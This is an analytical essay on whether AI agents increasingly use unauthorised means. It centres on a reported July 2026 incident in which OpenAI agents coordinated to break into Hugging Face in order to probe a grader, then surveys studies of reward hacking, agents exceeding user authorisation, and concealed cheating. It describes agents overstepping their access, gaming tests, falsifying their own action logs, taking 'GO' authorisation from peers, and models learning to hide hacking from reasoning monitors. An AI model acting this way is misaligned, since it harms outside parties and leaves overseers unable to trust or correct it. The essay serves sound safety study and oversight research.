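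The attack faded partly because a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. That day, an alert started the investigation that led OpenAI to its own agents.

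### One discovery, hundreds of users

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so if that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board. But of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% joined in.

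These figures don't fit the worked example in which each agent finds each forbidden route independently. Most of the 700 agents would probably never have found a way into Hugging Face on their own, but one agent found it, another reproduced it and posted the instructions, and the rest could use them. A typical agent's chance of getting a route therefore depends on the luckiest or most skilful agent in the group. METR believes the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Even a careful test of single agents would have underestimated what this group could do.

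### Why they attacked

On 21 July, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and said they had broken in to obtain test solutions. The investigators concluded instead that the agents already had the answers but believed a grader would reject them.

Some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and its published code. They inferred that a grader would check the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the correct answer too early, since the grader might notice where the answer first appeared. "Nearly all of their effort went into a different problem", according to the investigators quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That problem was convincing the grader that they had got the answer honestly.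 The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. Any of these agents could have received full marks by submitting the answer it already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI calls the episode a "failed metagame", where metagaming means reasoning about how one is being graded in order to score better.

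METR had AI analysts label the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. These agents all joined during the hour when the most agents joined, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the grader or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
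| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt could serve both. In its August account, OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. That may be true for a minority of the agents, or for the early stages.

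The third row is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In two-thirds of the sample, the agents sought access and credentials that would be useful for many purposes, often with no clear idea of what they would do with them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that old records "could have novel exploration" and that it could "help broader ecosystem". Nothing in the reasoning METR quotes suggests that these agents sought power for its own sake. They were trying to pass a test and reasoned that more access might help.

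### What the agents understood

These agents seem to have understood fairly well what OpenAI wanted. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

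An agent's written reasoning may not show what causes its behaviour. Here it matches what the agents did, since an agent that thought its cheating was permitted would have had little reason to spend days disguising it. Although they were wrong about the grader, the agents correctly understood what OpenAI wanted, but this understanding made little difference to most of them.

The agents' goals are harder to identify. A number of them took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that the others could learn something about the grader. An agent that wanted only a passing grade for itself should not have done this. One agent that still had a very large budget worried that this "forfeits our chance?", but gave in after others urged it on: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Some of these volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out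 of budget or thought the grader would fail them anyway. Others reasoned explicitly about helping their peers. The agents' behaviour had become organised around the group's project, which no person had assigned.

### Four patterns in the behaviour

OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers intended) that contributed to the incident. These were reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

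OpenAI traced the reward hacking back to training. In one exercise, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent wondered whether it was allowed to get the original and copy it, concluded "We just need solve. Fine." and did so. The copy earned a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating of this kind had become more frequent as the run went on. This supports the explanation that agents take forbidden routes because training rewards results and gives too little weight to methods. The evidence comes from OpenAI's review of its own training, which the outside investigators did not examine.

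The tasks the agents discussed reflect their persistence. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, which made each one about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop. But OpenAI also found that agents allowed to do more reasoning were more likely to join the board. Extra time on a task they couldn't solve gave them more opportunity to look for something else to work on.

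OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication arose from legitimate training that teaches agents to divide up work using an official tool. Some agents learned to improvise a channel when they had no such tool. In the training run OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The fourth pattern is clearest in an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

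In its technical report, OpenAI calls this "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The scale was probably exceptional, but the individual conditions are much more common. OpenAI wants persistent models because long tasks require them, and it admits it can't ensure that every training problem is solvable. The behaviour also didn't depend on ExploitGym. Four days before the note about the protein file, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet had tried to break through the same internal service because it couldn't open some links.

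### Refusals, quarrels and silence

Some agents refused to take part in the intrusion or held back from parts of it. One saw on the board that others were breaking into Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but chose not to because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

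In one exchange, an agent proposed sending a polite email to ask a researcher for access to a dataset, and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent complied. The objecting agent's name on the board suggests that it was the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. It evidently had some scruples, but it objected more to emailing a stranger than to using a stranger's password. METR concluded that ethical concerns only rarely limited what agents did.

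The agents also coordinated badly. They overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to respond. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an action nobody wanted. Several were confident they knew why their computers kept restarting, but were soon proved wrong. On 9 July seven agents stopped running within five minutes, apparently because an experiment had disabled them. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a badly coordinated group working from a false belief still got deep into another company's systems.

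METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, none of which did. One reasoned that reporting was not its task. Others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one, and some reported problems to the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people either. Most of their concealment targeted the imaginary grader and automated security checks. The clearest exceptions were a few misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious files and code on Hugging Face.

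The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least a fifth showed clear interest in this, and METR found successful alterations in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received. If agents learn to alter the records that investigators depend on, later incidents will be harder to reconstruct than this one.

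### How far to trust the account

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first visit they had 80 transcripts, and they later received about 200 more. They and OpenAI then found that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test its coverage, METR took 100 random messages and looked for their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. METR estimates that the final data cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators learned of the successful record-tampering only on the third visit.

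The investigators had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analyst described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious, and a second analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR found no case of deliberate lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. The finding that agents rarely deceived humans therefore deserves less weight than the number of messages or the order of events, which people could check more directly.

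OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty passages, so the report paraphrases many others. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report says so. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also admit that their wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced some of their drafting decisions. One reader of the report's LessWrong post blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the kind of access and editorial independence that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

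METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, all of which were outside the agreement. It could not run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. As Forlini pointed out, OpenAI has also not published the exact prompt. METR's description of the instructions makes it unlikely that the prompt invited the attack, but the exact wording might help to explain why so few agents gave up.

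### Which premises the case bears on

The case most strongly supports premise 2, that agents use unforeseen means, including ones their overseers would have forbidden. Hundreds of agents did so to get a passing grade, and many wrote that they were exceeding their instructions.

The intrusion supports premise 1 only in part. The agents found means that OpenAI had not listed, but the case includes no comparison with weaker agents, so it doesn't support the premise's claim that more capable agents find more of them. The research model accounted for 95% of the activity, but it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol and had different training, and OpenAI may have started more agents that used it.

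The case is also relevant to premise 3, about speed, because OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. On premise 6, it shows that agents in a test can harm parties outside it. The damage was limited, and Hugging Face contained it. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

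The intrusion involved only two models over one month, which is too little evidence to establish premise 4, that capability will keep growing. It also doesn't settle premise 5, that today's behaviour carries over to later agents. The model that did most of the damage was never meant for customers and ran without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI reports far less of this behaviour under the settings it uses in its products. OpenAI is also changing how it trains later models because of what these agents did.

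## Whether unauthorised means become more common as agents improve

Unlike the Hugging Face case, several studies compare weaker and stronger models directly. Their results are mixed on whether unauthorised behaviour becomes more common, partly because they measured different things. An agent can act without authorisation more often, in more elaborate ways or with more harmful effects, and one of these can change without the others.

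Suppose one agent reads private files without permission in one task out of ten and does £10 of damage each time. Its successor oversteps in only one task out of a thousand, but does £10,000 of damage each time. The successor oversteps a hundred times less often, yet the expected damage per task has risen from £1 to £10. A company that tracked only the frequency would wrongly conclude that the successor was less harmful.

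### Thresholds and over-optimisation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained software agents on simulated tasks with slightly wrong measures of success. They made the agents more capable, for example by using larger neural networks or training them for longer. The more capable agents often scored higher on the wrong measure and lower on the right one.

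One task was to steer a car joining a busy motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the measure was average speed. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it first, because merging slows down the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed but left the car stationary. The behaviour changed abruptly once the networks passed a certain size, so tests on only the small ones would have shown no sign of it. Pan and colleagues called such abrupt changes phase transitions.

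Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a smoother pattern in language models. Developers often train a language model against a second model that predicts how people would rate its answers. If they optimise too hard, the first model starts to exploit the second one's mistakes. To study this cheaply, Gao and colleagues let a large model stand in for the human raters, trained other models to imitate its ratings, and optimised against the imitations. They used a distance d for how far the optimised model had moved from its starting behaviour (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When they generated many answers and kept the one with the best predicted rating, the true rating changed by about

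R(d) = d(α − βd)

With reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely, the formula was about

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the true rating improves at first, and β how fast the imitation's mistakes reduce that gain. In the first formula, the true rating peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10, although the predicted rating may still be rising.

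Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the model that gives the answers. The larger one gave better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but did not over-optimise more. This differs from the motorway result. One likely reason is that the larger driving networks discovered a new strategy, while a model that only answers questions has less room to find one. Today's agents act with tools, so they seem closer to the driving networks.

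### Tests that only a cheat can pass

The cleanest way to measure how often agents cheat is to give them tasks they can't complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took ordinary programming exercises and altered the automatic tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might imply that the answer is 2 while a test requires 3. The agents' instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Any pass therefore violates the instructions, so researchers can count violations without guessing at the agent's motives.

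GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of these tasks when they came from realistic software projects, but only 2.9% when they were short, self-contained puzzles. Models that did better on the original exercises generally cheated more. Anthropic's models were an exception, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Passing by cheating takes skill as well as willingness. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails is counted as honest, so the rate measures something closer to the product pq in the earlier worked example than to propensity alone. Some of the rise with capability may therefore come from models getting better at cheating rather than more inclined to try it.

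Instructions also had a very large effect. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones, while OpenAI's o3 went from over 85% to 33%. On the software projects, an explicit option to stop and call a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Opus 4.1's much less. Without that option, the three models' rates were within about five percentage points of each other. Comparing two generations of models therefore means little unless both had the same instructions and the same option to stop.

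METR had found similar unevenness a few months earlier. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks but in less than 1% on a larger set of software tasks. The research tasks let o3 see the code that scored its work, which METR thought explained most of the gap. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results of an experiment in which METR varied the instructions. The cheating rate was 80% with the original wording, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

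Threats may work better. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week replication project on its blog in which o3 cheated in all ten runs of one task. When the experimenter added a line saying any attempt at cheating would mean disqualification, o3 cheated in three out of ten. The drop is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from one model on one task, and the experimenter called the method brittle.

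### From one generation to the next

The research group Palisade told OpenAI's models to win a chess game against an engine they could not beat. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that the earlier o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of its runs, while the later o3 cheated in 88% and never won a game normally.

Rogero's survey concludes that the evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. That conclusion carries some weight because he wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligent AI. Rogero reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found more cheating among more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. A study called SpecBench found less reward hacking by more capable models, but METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than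 any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

Differences in task difficulty could explain much of this disagreement. Suppose an agent cheats on half of the tasks it can't complete honestly. If it can't complete 40% of its tasks honestly, it cheats on 20% of all its tasks. A stronger agent with the same disposition might be unable to complete only 10% honestly, and so cheat on 5%. But people tend to give stronger agents harder work, and if that raises the 10% back to 40%, the cheating rate returns to 20%. A fixed benchmark can therefore show cheating decline while users see no improvement. Rogero cites a benchmark study by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions.

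A stronger test compares the same model before and after a change in training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of openly available models, in eight settings where cheating takes little skill. The second model in each pair had extra training in reasoning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results after writing out its thoughts. In one setting, an agent that has missed its quarterly sales quota can appear to meet it by recording a sale that doesn't count.

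The trained model cheated more in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. For example, if the original model cheated 20% of the time, the trained one would cheat between 26% and 54% of the time. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, perhaps because most of the reward in this kind of training comes from mathematics and programming. The original models sometimes got stuck in the harder settings before they had a chance to cheat, so greater skill explains part of the increase here as well.

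Raising a model's reasoning effort had a smaller effect on cheating than training it to reason. All six models in that comparison cheated more at high effort than at low, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. This supports the view that the behaviour comes from what developers reward rather than from intelligence itself. Differences between companies also support it, since xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rate of the leading models and Anthropic's Claude models the lowest. If this view is right, cheating will rise with capability only while the methods developers use to make models more capable also teach them to cheat.

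### Exceeding an assignment

Besides cheating on tests, agents can exceed what a user has authorised. For example, a user might ask an agent which emails could be deleted and find that it has already deleted some. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding an assignment and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task has a list of actions that the user did not authorise. No technical barrier prevents these actions, but the agent can finish the task without them. If the agent asks a question, a simulated user answers.

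Four models each attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents went outside their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate for individual set-ups ranged from 10.5% for one using GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3. Another AI model judged whether agents had gone outside their authority, and a human annotator agreed with 97 of the 100 such judgements that Zhang and colleagues checked.

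Across the 24 set-ups, there was no correlation between how many tasks an agent completed and how often it exceeded its authority. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks but exceeded their authority at different rates. The study compares four models from different companies rather than successive generations, so it can't show a trend. Its results do suggest that how well an agent completes tasks is largely separate from whether it stays within its authority.

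| Comparison | Lower-rate condition | Higher-rate condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | High: 19.1% | Low: 19.3% |
| Effect of the unauthorised action | Direct harm: 17.9% | No direct harm: 20.8% |
| Source of the pressure | Planted by an attacker: 17.6% | Ordinary circumstances: 23.5% |
| Consulting the user before finishing | Consulted: 14.0% | Did not: 21.6% |

The differences for reasoning effort and harm could easily be due to chance. An agent that consults the user may also be more cautious in other ways, so the last row doesn't prove that asking the user prevents overstepping.

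Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, and put the same sort of pressure into each. Ordinary errands contain less of it, so the overall rate doesn't justify their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one. The study also misses any unauthorised action that isn't on a task's list, and each run was limited to five minutes.

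GPT-5.6 Sol's propensity to use unauthorised means depends heavily on the situation, so a single rate describes it poorly. It had the lowest rate of any set-up in this study but the highest cheating rate in METR's, and it took part in the Hugging Face attack.

Stronger models look considerably better in *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on company tasks where the same action may or may not be authorised and the agent has to find out which. Among runs in which agents gathered enough evidence before acting, the four strongest set-ups made the right decision in 97–100% of the unauthorised cases, compared with 55–60% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed models. The Doubao-Seed error rate was therefore more than ten times as high. An improvement of this size could offset the tenfold rise in capability in the earlier worked example.

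There are two reasons not to rely on this comparison. First, the percentages leave out runs in which an agent acted before it had the evidence, and most failures came from acting too soon or never finding the evidence. The strongest models did better here too, with GPT-6 Astra acting prematurely in 7% of runs, compared with 33% across all models. Second, the comparison doesn't cover what an agent does when the authorised route fails, which is when the agents at OpenAI went wrong.

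*BABA-Bench* (2026) has agents arrange medical care for simulated patients, and its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents break rules because doing so is quicker. Among runs that achieved everything the patient needed, those with a violation took 80 steps on average and those without took 56. When the same model did the same task both ways, the run with the violation was shorter in only a third of 75 pairs. Many of the agents had read the rule they broke. For instance, they scheduled treatment without the patient's consent despite having read when to get it. This looks more like losing track of a requirement during a long task than cleverly searching for a better plan.

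### Wrong goals and random errors

If agents break rules mostly because they lose track of what they are doing, counting violations gives a misleading idea of the danger. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis that very capable systems will fail mainly in inconsistent ways, as in an industrial accident, rather than by competently pursuing a wrong goal. A system that failed inconsistently could still do serious damage, but it would not keep finding new ways around its overseers to reach the same goal.

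Their method is to give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much individual results scatter around that average. Suppose an agent should transfer £100. If it sends £110 every time, the bias is 10, the variance is zero and the squared error is 100. If it sends £90 half the time and £110 the other half, the bias is zero, but the variance and the squared error are both 100. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

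They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because when they compared a model's longer answers to a question with its shorter answers to the same question, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer ones, although accuracy was about the same.

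The effect of model size varied. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but at least as inconsistent as smaller ones on the hardest questions, though this last trend was rather noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of various sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

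This is good evidence against assuming that a more capable agent is automatically more single-minded. It is easy to overstate, though, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If a small model has an error of 100, of which 50 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 20, of which 16 is variance, incoherence rises from 50% to 80% even though variance falls by about two-thirds. Larger models in the study made fewer errors overall.

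The bigger limitation is that the tasks were scored against correct answers and tests, measures that Hägele and colleagues believed had no important flaw. They point out that bias can arise because a model fails to learn its training objective or because the objective differs from what the developers wanted. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, which is the condition for reward hacking, the second kind of bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. They conclude that research on reward hacking and badly specified goals becomes more important, which is closer to premise 2 than the paper's title suggests.

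Real incidents can also combine poor coordination with persistence, as when OpenAI's agents kept working on the same mistaken project for days. Inconsistent agents may be harder to correct, too. Averaging ten answers to a question cuts the variance to a tenth, but actions such as cancelling a booking can't be averaged.

### More elaborate and more harmful breaches

The evidence is less divided on whether unauthorised means become more elaborate than on whether they become more common. Rogero traces a progression from early game-playing programs, which found flaws in their scoring by accident, to agents that reason explicitly about fooling a grader and coordinate attacks. This nearly follows from premise 1, because an agent that can complete longer honest tasks can also complete longer dishonest ones.

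METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions. An AI grader scored each case for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to conceal this. In 25 cases, the agent did both to some degree. In five, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The Hugging Face agents later went a little further, making small but successful changes to records of their own actions.

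A more alarming case came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the institute's incident report on an agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project during a test of hacking skill. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent manipulative messages to real people, which the institute had never seen an agent do before.

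The harm an agent can do depends on its access to the outside world as well as its skill, so a weak agent with that access can cause trouble that a much stronger one in a sealed test cannot. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude models acting on real websites, including US government sites, in ways nobody had intended. Usually the model had found a way past a restriction. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet.

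Agents also show little sign of holding back when the stakes are higher. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the prospect of direct harm made no clear difference. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a more direct experiment. After training on examples of reward hacking that did minor harm, models hacked successfully in 78% of tasks where this meant serious harm, up from 28% before. The hacking generalised further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and two models can't establish a trend, but the comparison is some evidence against the idea that a stronger model would learn a bad habit more narrowly.

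### Why counting incidents cannot show a trend

Lists of incidents are useful for learning what agents can do. They are nearly useless for learning whether agents do it more often. The number of incidents that reach the public is roughly

reported incidents = N × r × d × s

where N is the number of tasks that agents carry out, r is the share in which they overstep, d is the share of those breaches that somebody detects, and s is the share of detected breaches that somebody makes public. Only r is a propensity. If agents do five times as many tasks as last year and better monitoring doubles d, reports rise tenfold with no change in behaviour. If r had halved at the same time, they would still rise fivefold.

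The incident counts in METR's list could easily be mistaken for evidence that unauthorised means become more common as agents improve. The list includes one incident from Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4.6, seven from the report on Opus 4.7 and thirteen from the report on the stronger Mythos Preview. METR included whatever incidents companies had described in enough detail, so a company that investigates carefully and writes frankly will contribute more of them. Another 18 came from METR's own evaluations, chosen from more than 100 successful cheats because they seemed the most interesting. Two came from companies that wished to remain anonymous, and three from an OpenAI blog post.

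Disclosure can also come long after the event. Techdirt reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and that OpenAI seems to have known for months before this became public. An annual count could miss such an incident or put it in the wrong year.

One attempt to deal with the problem compares the rise in incidents with the rise in online discussion. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a review of more than 180,000 transcripts, gathered between October 2025 and March 2026, which identified 698 incidents of apparent scheming. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. Relative to discussion, incidents rose nearly threefold, so greater public interest probably doesn't explain all of the increase. But discussion is a poor substitute for N, because the number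 of tasks people gave to agents could have tripled in those six months without tripling the conversation about scheming.

A sample of ordinary use is better. Rogero cites Transluce, a nonprofit that examined real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found a severe case in nearly 2% of the sessions. Because that figure is a rate, repeating the exercise with later models on similar work could reveal a trend. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The logs would be far more useful if companies also published how many tasks their agents had carried out.

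### A penalty that hid the behaviour

Developers often look for cheating by reading a model's written reasoning, but a model can learn to stop writing about cheating. The measured rate can then fall even if the denominator is good and the model cheats as often as before. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that was not part of any model Google released, a penalty on reward hacking had affected the model's written reasoning.

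During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

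Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total rose by the same 26%, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have become four times as common, while the ones it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the 26% comes from features of the solutions, not a count of shortcuts. But an overseer who measured the problem by the model's vocabulary would have reported a 61% fall even though the problem was getting worse.

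*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a case similar to Google's, in which a model was trained with a common penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its original behaviour. The model still learned to cheat, and it wrote reasoning in which it appeared to be solving the problem honestly, even though nobody had set out to punish it for admitting to cheating.

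Cheating may also become harder to detect as tasks become more complex. On ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short puzzles but only 42–65% on realistic software projects. If stronger agents spend more of their time on complex work, overseers will miss a larger share of the cheating, and the measured rate will be lower than the true rate. Zhong and colleagues could calculate how much their monitors missed only because passing one of the benchmark's tests was itself proof of cheating.

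## What speed does to human oversight

When a monitor misses a forbidden action, the agent can take more. Premise 3 is that agents act faster than overseers can respond. How much an agent does before someone stops it depends on its speed and on how long people take to notice and decide what to do. In OpenAI's case, that delay mattered far more than the agent's speed.

### Pace, numbers and hours

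An agent can be fast because it spends little time on each action. A company can also run hundreds of agents in parallel, and they can work through nights and weekends. A person may be able to follow one agent for an hour, but not for a week, and not hundreds at once.

In the Hugging Face attack, the number of agents and how long they ran mattered more than how fast they took each action. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from a four-and-a-half-day period, according to a company account quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is fewer than three actions a minute. A person could read at that pace for a while, but spending one minute on each action would take 293 hours, or more than seven 40-hour weeks. The count also leaves out a lot, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from logs on a single sandbox. On the message board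 alone, agents posted nearly ten messages and files a minute for five days.

The timing also made oversight harder. The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, which was late Friday evening in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. By early Sunday they had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the company locked them out on Monday.

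### Actions before a stop

If a group of agents works at a steady rate, then

actions before a stop = agents × actions per minute × response time

where the rate is for each agent, and

response time = detection + decision + shutdown

Suppose 700 agents, about as many as joined the attack, each take one action a minute, and overseers need five days to detect the problem, 30 minutes to decide what to do and 10 minutes to shut the agents down. The rate and the times are invented. The agents would take about 5 million actions before the overseers detected the problem, and another 21,000 while they decided what to do.

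| Change | Response time | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,240 minutes | 5,068,000 |
| Halve decision and shutdown times | 7,220 minutes | 5,054,000 |
| Halve the agents' speed | 7,240 minutes | 2,534,000 |
| Detect the problem within an hour | 100 minutes | 70,000 |

The company would have to make the agents about 72 times slower to cut the number of actions from 5 million to 70,000, and would lose most of the benefit of using them. Once detection takes only an hour, deciding what to do and shutting the agents down make up 40% of the delay, so those steps are worth shortening too.

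The relation treats every action alike, although most may be harmless. It also assumes a constant number of agents, which understates the effect of delay when agents recruit each other. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, according to METR. If the number of agents doubles every hour, about half of all their actions happen in the last hour before they are stopped.

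### Two market failures without AI agents

Financial markets have dealt with fast machines for longer than AI companies have. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. A fund manager had set a program to sell E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three minutes. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. For another minute and a half, the traders mostly traded contracts among themselves.

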